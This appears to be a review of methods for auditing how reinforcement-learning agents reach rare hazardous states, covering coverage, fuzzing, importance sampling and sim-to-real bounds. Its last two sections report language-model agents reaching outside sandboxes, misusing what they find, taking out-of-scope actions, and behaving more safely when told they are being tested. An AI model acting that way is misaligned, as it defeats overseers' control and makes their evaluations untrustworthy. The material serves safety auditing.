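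Crash counts can also consist mostly of repeats. He et al. divided each variable into 100 bins and counted the cells that contained at least one crash. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz's 268 crashes fell into 17 cells. Without curiosity, it found only 46 crashes, but these fell into about 8 cells. Curiosity produced almost six times as many crashes but only about twice as many distinct ones. Distinct crashes matter more to an auditor who wants to know which hazards exist, and breadth may help more with those than with the total. The replication partly fits this. On the car and Coop Navi, random tests seemed to find a wider range of faults than the fuzzers, which concentrated on certain clusters.

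### The number of tests as a confounder

Software engineers have faced the same problem with code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. A larger set of tests usually executes more code and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found would rise together even if executing more code didn't help find faults. For example, if every test has a 1% chance of revealing a fault regardless of the code it executes, 1,000 tests will on average reveal ten times as many faults as 100 tests, and will usually have higher coverage too.

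In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes separated the effect of coverage from the effect of having more tests. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, inserted artificial faults into the programs, and counted how many each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detected faults was only low to moderate.

An auditor can run a similar check on a large campaign that has already found failures. They draw many random groups of 100 episodes from the record, calculate each group's coverage, and check whether groups with higher coverage contain more distinct failures. If they don't, there is little reason to prefer higher coverage in that environment. The check is impossible for a hazard that never occurred in the campaign.

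### Tests aimed at danger

A tester can look for states that seem likely to precede a failure instead of looking for new states. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, a program that does this. It trains a classifier on episodes with known outcomes, then repeatedly alters and recombines episodes and keeps those that the classifier predicts are likely to fail. On a cart that balances a pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes, while the same number of random tests found 1,789. On a car in a valley, the counts were 466 and 390.

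These failures were common. About a third of the random tests on the cart failed, and 733 of the classifier's 2,111 training episodes were faulty. In the corridor, 2,111 episodes would almost certainly never enter the hazard state, so a classifier would have no failures to learn from.

*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026), the most recent comparison, compares this approach directly with a novelty-guided search. A failure here is an episode in which a team of agents divides its reward very unevenly. FairTest searches for failures with a failure predictor and a measure of how undecided the agents are between actions. The novelty-guided competitor is GMT, which He and colleagues call G-Model. IQL and QMIX are two ways of training the team. Each entry gives the number of failures and the share of cells that the failing episodes touched.

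| Task and training method | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, IQL | 546, 38.6% | 1,127, 39.1% |
| Covering landmarks, QMIX | 736, 53.1% | 1,055, 44.1% |
| Foraging, IQL | 6,576, 99.1% | 20,592, 98.5% |
| Foraging, QMIX | 6,369, 98.6% | 19,403, 96.7% |
| Pursuit, IQL | 499, 41.6% | 4,523, 88.9% |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 273, 33.8% | 1,931, 82.1% |

In three of the six settings, GMT found far fewer failures, but they covered more cells. This happened even though the coverage measure counts only cells that failing episodes touched, which favours whichever method finds more failures. In the pursuit task, GMT found fewer failures than even random testing.

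The size of FairTest's advantage is less certain. Wang and Xie state a budget of 18,000 episodes per run but report more than 19,000 failures in both foraging settings, so the methods may not have had equal budgets. Aiming at predicted failures also doesn't always help. STARLA, which takes this approach but was designed for single agents, did worse than random testing in all six settings.

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, start their tests in boundary states. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action in it might lead to a bad state, from which every policy ends in an unsafe state. To find these states, a search program works through a level of Super Mario Bros. and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The boundary states are the points on its final route where it had to back up. The tests bring the agent to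 these states with prerecorded moves and then let its own policy take over for 40 steps.

The least safe agent failed about 38% of these tests and the safest about 10%. An agent may rarely enter the tested states on its own, so these failure rates are not hitting probabilities. If every route to a hazard passes through one boundary state, and the agent enters that state at most once per episode, the auditor can calculate the hitting probability by multiplying the probability of entering the state by the failure rate from there. For example, an agent that enters the state in one of every 1,000 episodes and then fails 10% of the time has a hitting probability of one in 10,000.

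Cell 99 of the corridor is a boundary state, and an agent that starts there does not have to walk down the corridor first. Starting there does not make the door open more often, so the auditor would still need millions of attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it open. Boundary tests are therefore useful for hazards that are hard to get near, but much less useful for hazards that depend on a rare chance event.

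### Making rare failures common

For rare chance events, an auditor with a simulator can make the event more frequent and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability of run $i$ under normal conditions and $Q(x_i)$ its probability under the altered ones, the estimate from $n$ altered runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

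Suppose a robot crosses a narrow bridge in ten steps. Its wheels have a 1% chance of slipping on each step, independently of the other steps, and it falls if they slip three or more times. The auditor simulates 1,000 crossings with the chance of a slip raised to 30%. A run with exactly three slips gets a weight of $(0.01/0.3)^3 \times (0.99/0.7)^7$, or about 0.00042.

| Slips | Expected runs | Weight of each run | Total weight |
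|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 267 | 0.00042 | 0.1118 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.0000099 | 0.0020 |
| 5 or more | 150 | At most 0.00000023 | 0.00002 |

The robot falls in about 62% of the altered runs, but the weights add up to only 0.114. Dividing this sum by 1,000 gives a hitting probability of 0.000114, or about one in 8,800, which is correct. The typical error is about 5%. Ordinary testing would need about 3.4 million runs for the same accuracy, and 1,000 ordinary runs would have an 89% chance of containing no falls.

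The method can also make an agent look far too safe. If the auditor raises the slip probability to 90%, the robot falls in almost every run, usually after eight or more slips. Under normal conditions, nearly all falls involve exactly three slips, but at the raised probability only one run in 114,000 has exactly three. An estimate from 1,000 runs will usually be more than a thousand times too low, and the many recorded falls may give the auditor false confidence in it.

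The auditor therefore needs to know roughly how failures happen before choosing what to alter. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed learning this from related but less robust agents, which fail more often. They trained a predictor on those failures, used it to select dangerous situations for testing the final agent, and applied a correction like the one above to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, the method found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. It relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to the weaker ones.

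Importance sampling also requires the normal probability of whatever the auditor alters. For the corridor door, an auditor who knew that probability would already have the answer. The method is more useful when the auditor knows how often each part of a system goes wrong but not how often several parts go wrong together. The auditor can then use the same records to estimate probabilities under other conditions. If the wheels will slip on 2% of steps after release instead of 1%, the auditor can recalculate the weights without new runs, and the estimated probability of a fall rises to about one in 1,200.

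## What past visits predict about where an agent goes next

How well a test log predicts an agent's later visits depends on how the agent chooses its actions after the test. It may keep its frozen policy, continue learning, or receive a task. The same log supports a different forecast in each case, even if the environment stays the same as in the sandbox.

### A frozen policy

Past visit frequencies predict future ones if the policy is frozen and every episode starts afresh from the same mix of starting states, because the test episodes and later ones are then repeats of the same process. Suppose an agent entered a storeroom in 2,000 of 10,000 test episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the storeroom's hitting probability runs from 19.2% to 20.8%, so an auditor can expect the agent to enter it in about 200 of the next 1,000 episodes.

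This forecast holds only for runs as long as the tested ones. If a robot's battery lasts 150 steps and each test episode ends after 100, no number of test episodes will show what the robot does with a flat battery. A risk that stays constant from step to step also adds up over a longer run, as it does over many episodes.

Forecasts based on past visits can also fail when the agent has memory. In *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) train an agent that bases each move on everything it has done in the episode, in order to spread its visits within that episode. On a grid of 16 cells, the ideal route enters every cell exactly once, so a visit to a cell during such an episode suggests that the agent will not go there next. Past episodes can still predict later ones if the agent's memory is cleared between them,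 because the episodes remain independent repeats.

If the agent's memory carries over between episodes, the forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot inspects ten rooms in a fixed order, one per episode, and remembers where it left off. After nine episodes, the log contains no visit to the tenth room. The bound for events that have never occurred gives at most a 28% chance of a visit in the next episode, but the robot is certain to go there.

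SUN, the exploration method by Yang and colleagues, stores a visit count with each remembered state and updates these counts as new states come in. An auditor could easily overlook this memory and freeze only the neural networks, but the counts would still update and the agent would keep changing its goals. An auditor who wants a frozen policy has to freeze the counts as well, or reset them before each episode both in the test and after release.

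Rare starting states are the remaining difficulty. If $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s_0$, the hitting probability for a set of states $B$ is an average over all the starts:

$$p^{\pi}(B) = \sum_{s_0} \mu(s_0)\,p^{\pi}(B \mid s_0)$$

Suppose one episode in 1,000 starts in a loading bay, and the agent enters a hazard state in half of those episodes but in no others. The overall hitting probability is one in 2,000. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of including no episode that starts in the loading bay. As with boundary states, an auditor could instead start 100 episodes there and multiply the share that enter the hazard by the known frequency of loading-bay starts.

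### An agent that keeps seeking novelty

For an agent that still learns and earns a bonus for novelty, past frequencies can point in the wrong direction. A simple bonus is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to a state. Suppose two rooms are equally easy to reach:

| Room | Earlier visits | Share of past visits | Bonus for the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| B | 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

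If an agent has visited room A once and room B 10,000 times, and the exploration bonus is larger for less-visited rooms, an agent that always goes where the bonus is highest will choose room A next. It will keep choosing room A until both rooms have 10,000 visits. A forecast based on past visit frequencies would have predicted only about one visit in 10,000 to room A.

Distance weakens the agent's preference for less-visited places but rarely reverses it. SUN multiplies the bonus by a reachability value, which is $\gamma^k$ for a goal the agent is sure to reach in $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, room A, 100 steps away, scores 0.366, while room B, one step away, scores 0.000099. If the agent always chooses from the same spot and room B's count stays the same, it prefers room A until it has visited that room about 3,700 times. If it has visited room A only once, it prefers room B only when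 room A is at least 918 steps away.

States that the agent can hardly ever reach are an exception. Suppose the corridor agent's memory contains one entry into the hazard state behind the door. From the entrance, that state has a reachability value of $3.66 \times 10^{-7}$, so even with a bonus of 1 it scores far below the 0.000099 that cell 1 scores with 10,000 visits. An agent guided by novelty alone would give the hazard state the top score and set out for the door in every episode. Yang and colleagues criticise several earlier methods for committing to rare goals without checking whether the agent can reach them.

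An auditor who knows the bonus formula can calculate the agent's scores and list the states it is likely to aim for. The list goes out of date quickly because each visit changes the counts. It also covers only states the agent has already visited, although the agent may well pass through new ones on its way to a rarely visited state.

### Agents that must try everything

A bonus of $1/n$ shrinks with every visit but never reaches zero, so curiosity might eventually lead an agent into every trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this happens to agents with a certain kind of performance guarantee.

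Their agents do receive rewards, between 0 and 1 at each step, and are never reset. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The definition comes from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs such an agent, at least in theory.

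"Best possible" here means the best from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing is already optimal. Leike (2016) pointed out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this definition gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even forces it to explore them, since any of them might contain a large reward.

The proof turns this remark into a theorem:

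1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as pushing at a door, exactly $n$ times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical up to that point, except that push number $n+1$ brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the extra push. In the second environment, its value stays below the best possible one, which contradicts the guarantee.
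4. The agent must therefore push infinitely often. If each push has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing some event, the chance that the event has not happened after $m$ pushes is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which shrinks to zero.

It follows that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself. They accept that this description would not suit a chess program. It also would not suit a robot whose owner has blocked off a dangerous doorway.

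If a robot stayed in the corridor permanently and had a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the door on each try, its chance of still being safe after 14 million tries would be below one in a million. The theorem does not bound how long this would take, because it does not limit how long the agent waits between tries.

Besides the guarantee, the result needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", which is that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could safely stop exploring. They add that even without this assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would be destroyed or incapacitated. A weaker guarantee, which requires optimal performance only on average over time, leads to almost the same conclusion, but only for opportunities that keep recurring at a positive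 rate.

Exploration methods used in practice, including SUN, have no guarantee that holds in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't prove that they will meet every trap. But the last step of the proof applies to any agent that keeps repeating an action with a fixed risk.

### Replies to the result

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, objected that people do not need exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. The objection is sound as far as the theorem goes, because the proof depends on a world where the next push at the door suddenly brings endless reward, and an agent that rules out such worlds can stop pushing. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" about physics, and that more ordinary uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge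 and risking destruction.

The paper does not recommend Bayes-optimal agents, which weigh possible worlds by their probability and maximise expected reward, because such an agent can decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. The paper gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 at every step after that. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries it again.

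For a Bayesian agent, a low visit count for a state may mean that the agent has stopped seeking out that state. Cohen said that the amount of exploration depends entirely on the agent's initial beliefs, so nothing ensures that it stops exploring at the right point. An auditor would have to examine those beliefs, which visit counts do not reveal.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices and otherwise maximises reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over falls to zero.

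The experiment placed Mentee in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Its exploration is safe only if the mentor is safe, and it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

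*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) is the most substantial later reply. They reject asymptotic optimality as a goal because an agent that has ruined everything can still achieve it. Instead, they compare the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent forever. Their agent asks the mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a request for help both go to zero, even with infinitely many states, whereas earlier results of this kind required a finite number.

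The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and its guarantee is weak when states have many variables. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions and about four million times as many in ten. An auditor should expect the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar states, where the mentor's judgement then determines where it goes.

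### An agent that receives a task

A later task can send an agent to places it seldom explored. Suppose a robot explores a warehouse with 1,000 rooms by crossing one randomly chosen room per episode. One room has a wet floor, where the robot falls in 1% of crossings, and a fall ends the episode. After 10,000 episodes, the robot's new task is to fetch parcels from the far side of that room.

| | Exploration | Parcel task |
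|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes that cross the wet room | 0.1% | 100% |
| Probability of a fall per episode | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected falls in 10,000 episodes | 0.1 | 100 |

The exploration log contains only about ten crossings of the wet room and has a 90% chance of containing no falls. A planner that estimates the effects of actions from the log will therefore probably estimate the risk of falling there as zero. More exploration of the same kind would improve this estimate slowly, because only one episode in 1,000 adds information about the room.

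An exploration record can still limit the risk under a later task if the auditor knows how much more often a new policy could take any given action in any given state. Let $K$ be the largest such ratio at any step of an episode. If entering the hazard ends the episode, then

$$p^{\text{task}}(B) \le K\,p^{\text{explore}}(B)$$

In the warehouse, $K$ is 1,000. With 10,000 exploration episodes and no falls, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is 3 in 10,000 during exploration, so the bound for any later task is 30%. Lowering the later-task bound to the true value of 1% would take about 300,000 exploration episodes without a fall.

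The theory of reward-free exploration allows much larger ratios. The bound by Jin and colleagues for significant states is $2SAH$, which is 160,000 for an environment with 1,000 states, four actions and 20 steps. An exploration policy could meet their guarantee while entering a state in only one episode out of 160,000, even if a later policy entered it every time. Multiplying the exploration bound by a ratio this large gives a number above 1, which does not limit the risk. An auditor can more safely freeze the policy computed for the task and test it again, because past frequencies do predict future ones when the policy is fixed.

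### Exploration with a limit on safety costs

Designers can also try to keep an agent away from danger while it explores. Constrained entropy maximisation (CEM), introduced by Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, looks for a policy whose visits are as widely spread as possible while its expected safety cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi} H(d^{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le c_{\max}$$

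Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, which in their experiments is 1 for each unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states and costs.
2. Calculate the average cost per episode, $\hat{c}$, and adjust a safety weight: $\omega \leftarrow \max(0,\ \omega + \lambda(\hat{c} - c_{\max}))$, where $\lambda$ is a step size.
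3. Change the policy slightly to raise the estimated entropy minus $\omega$ times the cost. The entropy estimate uses distances between recorded states, as in MEPOL.
4. Stop once the visitation distribution has shifted by a set amount, discard the data and collect a new batch.

For example, with a limit of 10 and a step size of 0.05, an average cost of 30 raises the weight by 1, while an average of 4 lowers it by 0.3. The agent therefore gives up more exploration to reduce cost when it is over the limit, and less when it is well below it.

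Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments with ten random seeds each. The simplest, described by two variables, was a flat area with a hazard in the middle. In the most complex, with 56 variables, a car had to avoid fixed hazards and moving obstacles. MEPOL, which ignores costs, explored widely in all five but exceeded the safety limit, and heat maps for the three simpler environments showed it covering the dangerous areas. Two versions of an existing safe learning method stayed within the limit but explored poorly in three environments. Only CEM ended up exploring widely with acceptable costs in every environment.

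The trained policies then guided agents that were learning a task in the two most complex environments. Agents guided by MEPOL's policy quickly earned high rewards but were not clearly safer than agents that learned from scratch. Agents guided by a safe policy that hardly explored earned lower rewards than agents with no guide. Agents guided by CEM's policy quickly earned high rewards and stayed safe during training.

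If a policy trained this way has a low visit count in an unsafe area, it may be avoiding that area, unlike a novelty seeker with a low count. But the agent learns which areas are unsafe by entering them. In *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), CEM trains in a controlled environment that permits unsafe interactions. The term *safe exploration* often has a stricter meaning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), for example, requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one.

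Training may still not end with an acceptable policy. Yang and Spaan show that CEM approaches the best trade-off under certain conditions, but Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, class it among heuristic methods without global guarantees. They also criticise guarantees that hold only on average over training. If half the policies exceed the limit by 10 and the other half stay 10 below it, the average meets the limit, but the designer may release a policy that exceeds it. Their method adds a penalty proportional to the square of any excess cost. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the last policy's entropy is close to the best achievable and that the policy exceeds the limit by at most a small amount in expectation.

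Both methods can constrain an average cost, but an average can hide rare disasters. Yang warns about this in the dissertation and proposes constraining the worst outcomes instead, for agents that already have a task. In the warehouse, a cost of 1 per fall averages 0.00001 per exploration episode, so any limit above that lets the robot keep crossing the wet room.

Both methods also need someone to specify the cost in advance. Yang and Spaan's agent does not initially know the cost function, but the environment has to report a cost whenever something unsafe happens. If nobody knows that the corridor's door leads to a hazard, the cost behind it is zero. The constraint then does not keep the agent away, and visiting the unfamiliar state raises the agent's entropy.

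## Why sandbox measurements miss rare dangerous states outside

An agent with a clean sandbox record may enter a hazard state soon after release, even if the auditor ran plenty of episodes and counted them correctly. How often an agent enters a hazard depends on which states exist, the transition probabilities between them and the policy. What appears in the log also depends on the state abstraction, which determines which states share an entry. A problem with any of these four can hide a hazard, and the corridor door can illustrate each case.

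| Cause | Sandbox | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The wall at cell 99 is solid | The wall has a door with a hazard behind it |
| Different probabilities | The door opens in one episode in a million | The door opens in one episode in ten |
| Merged states | The log has one entry for cell 100 and the empty cupboard behind the door | The log has the same single entry, but the door leads to an open shaft |
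| Test detection | The walls are grey, and the agent turns back at cell 50 | The walls are white, and the agent walks on to the door |

Mathematically, a state missing from the sandbox is an extreme case of a difference in probabilities, because its probability in the sandbox is zero. In practice, the difference between missing and rare states still matters. An auditor can find a door that opens once in a million episodes by running more episodes, or by making it open more often in a simulator, but neither method helps if the sandbox has a solid wall where the door would be.

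Merged states are harder to notice. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there keeps driving when a real ambulance approaches. The agent's state description has no feature that would identify an ambulance, so a road with one and a road without one have the same description. No amount of practice in the simulator can teach the agent to treat them differently, and adding ambulances to the simulator would not help until someone changed the description.

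A simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that share its description. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, which can't be ruled out by any number of good outcomes.

A neural network that receives camera images can respond to the colour of the walls even if nobody intended it to, so an agent can detect a test without anything like suspicion.

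### How far the outside rate can be from the sandbox rate

If the sandbox's transition probabilities are only slightly wrong, an auditor can calculate how much this could matter. The usual measure of the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any set of next states $C$:

$$\eta = \max_{s,a}\,\max_{C}\,\left|P_{\text{out}}(C \mid s,a) - P_{\text{in}}(C \mid s,a)\right|$$

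With $\eta = 0.001$, the sandbox gives the probability of every result of every action to within a tenth of a percentage point, which would be very accurate for a simulator by most standards.

We can compare the probabilities of reaching a set of states $B$ within $H$ steps in the sandbox and outside it by imagining the same frozen policy running in both environments at once.

1. Start both runs in the same state, and use the same random numbers for both, so that they take the same actions and move to the same next state whenever the probabilities allow it.
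2. As long as the runs have matched so far, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most $\eta$.
3. The chance that they match for all $H$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\eta)^H$.
4. If they match throughout, either both runs enter $B$ or neither does. The hitting probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance of a separation:

$$\left|p_{\text{out}}(B) - p_{\text{in}}(B)\right| \le 1-(1-\eta)^H \le H\eta$$

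With $\eta = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the simpler limit $H\eta$ is 10% and the sharper one is 9.5%. A hitting probability of one in a million in the sandbox could therefore be about 10% outside.

The $H\eta$ limit is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves it for the probability of being in a set of states at a given step. The limit extends to hitting probabilities if the state also records whether the agent has already entered the set.

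*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the sharper form and uses a two-state environment to show that the bound cannot be improved. In one version, the agent stays in the first state forever. In the other, it has a small chance of moving to the second state at each step. If that chance is 0.001, the hitting probability for the second state over 100 steps is zero in the first version and 9.5% in the second, which is exactly the difference the bound allows.

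The door alone could not produce such a large difference at $\eta = 0.001$, because it could open at most about once in 1,000 attempts outside and the agent makes one attempt per episode. To get close to 9.5%, the building would need a hazard at every step, such as a floor panel in each cell that gives way one time in 1,000. The bound has to allow for this because $\eta$ contains no information about where the two environments differ.

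In the building where the door opens in one episode in ten, $\eta$ is about 0.1, and $H\eta$ is 10. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless there, even though 99 of the 100 steps are identical to the sandbox. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the one-step errors along the agent's path in the real environment. In the corridor, these are zero for 99 steps and about 0.1 for the last, so their sum is almost exactly the true increase in risk. But to calculate that sum, an auditor has to know where the agent goes outside the sandbox and how wrong the sandbox is there.

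### Why more sandbox episodes do not help

If $n$ sandbox episodes contain no entry into a hazard, the bound for events that have never occurred limits the sandbox rate to about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The limit on the outside rate adds the transfer term:

$$p_{\text{out}} \le \frac{3}{n} + H\eta$$

| Clean sandbox episodes | Limit on the sandbox rate | Transfer term | Limit on the outside rate |
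|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% | 10.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 10% | 10.0003% |

Even an auditor who knew the sandbox rate exactly could not use this method to show that the outside rate is below 10%. Showing that it is at most two in a million would require an $\eta$ of $10^{-8}$ or less. To check that one action in one cell leads to a hazard no more often than that, the auditor would need about 300 million hazard-free attempts outside the sandbox.

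A limit on the relative increase in each transition's probability would help more. Suppose an engineer can show that no transition is more than 1% likelier outside than in the sandbox, so that a chance of one in a million could rise only to 1.01 in a million. Any 100-step path to the hazard is then at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely outside, so a sandbox rate of one in a million could rise to about 2.7 in a million at most. The corridor door violates this condition because it opens 100,000 times as often outside. A state missing from the sandbox also violates it, because transitions into that state have zero probability in the sandbox and a positive probability outside. The engineer would have to justify the condition by explaining what keeps the door shut, since counts of rare transitions are too small to establish it.

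Better coverage of the sandbox does not solve the problem either. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a simulator and two possible real environments that are both close to it. A policy covers all the simulator's features well, but however long it runs in the real environment, it does not collect enough data to identify the best policy there. Two environments can have similar transition probabilities and still differ in which features an agent needs to cover.

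### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, try to measure how much of deployment a dataset leaves poorly covered. They extend the missing mass that Good–Turing estimates by also counting states that the data contains too few times. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of state $x$ in deployment and $N_n(x)$ the number of times it appears among $n$ independent samples from deployment. For a threshold $\tau$, the blind-spot mass is

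$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x) < \tau]$$

With $\tau = 1$ this is the missing mass. With $\tau = 5$ it is the chance that the next situation appears fewer than five times in the data. A threshold above 1 is useful because a single harmless visit is weak evidence that a state is safe.

Their main experiments use motion sensors that people wear while they walk, climb stairs or fall. The public PAMAP2 dataset supplied 1,533 five-second recordings of two people doing 14 activities. Pal and colleagues first treated each activity as one state. They then added sensor tilt, which gave 44 states, and then movement intensity, which gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement.

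When they divided their own dataset of 1,674 recordings still more finely, the blind-spot mass at $\tau = 5$ was 94.9%. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. They take this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising for a small sample with many possible diagnoses. The other 14 had at most two different codes between them. The motion-sensor result, like any coverage figure, depends on how finely the researchers divided the states.

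The reported figures also omit the states that matter most here, those that never appeared in the sample. Although the framework builds on Good–Turing, Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability to calculate these figures. An unseen state therefore has a probability of zero and adds nothing, so the estimate at $\tau = 1$ is always zero.

The most serious limitation is that the samples have to come from deployment. In the paper's dataset, forward and backward falls make up 244 of the 1,674 recordings, or 15%, but people who wear a sensor at home spend far less than 15% of the day falling. The experimenters presumably recorded so many falls because a fall detector needs examples. That is sensible for training, but it makes the sample shares a poor estimate of $P$.

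An auditor who applied the measure to sandbox data would make the same mistake. For the corridor, 10,000 clean sandbox episodes give an estimate of zero for both blind-spot mass and discovery probability. In the building where the door opens in one episode in ten, 10% of episodes end in an unrecorded state. Twenty episodes there would have an 88% chance of revealing the door, but the discovery would harm the agent or someone else.

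Pal and colleagues also propose a version that multiplies each state's probability by a risk weight, for example 1.0 for a fall and 0.2 for walking. This accounts for harm but, as with a safety cost, someone who already knows about a hazard has to set its weight.

### Language-model agents that left their test environments

In recent recorded cases, language-model agents reached places that their operators had put out of bounds. These agents were pursuing tasks, so the rates at which they reached such places do not carry over to reward-free explorers.

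The AI developer Anthropic tests for sandbox escape with an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help the model finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of these scenarios, and that the newest models misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios.

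Misuse was far more common in older models. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 across more than 1,700 scenarios. The report says Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, and it warns that the rates come from particular test environments and are not risk probabilities for real use.

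This caution is justified because every scenario contains both a weakness and a temptation. As with boundary tests, an auditor would have to multiply the rates by how often comparable situations arise in real use, and Siren does not measure that frequency.

Agents have also reached real systems during tests. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the UK government's AI Security Institute examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox.

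In another case, the operators wrongly believed that their sandbox could not reach real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's prompt described a simulated environment without internet access, but the configuration provided access. An auditor who calculated the reachable set from the written description would have left out the states involving real systems.

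### Evidence that agents respond to tests

Test detection would show most clearly as a change in behaviour when only the signs of a test change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes such an experiment in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. When the experiment added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The post calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

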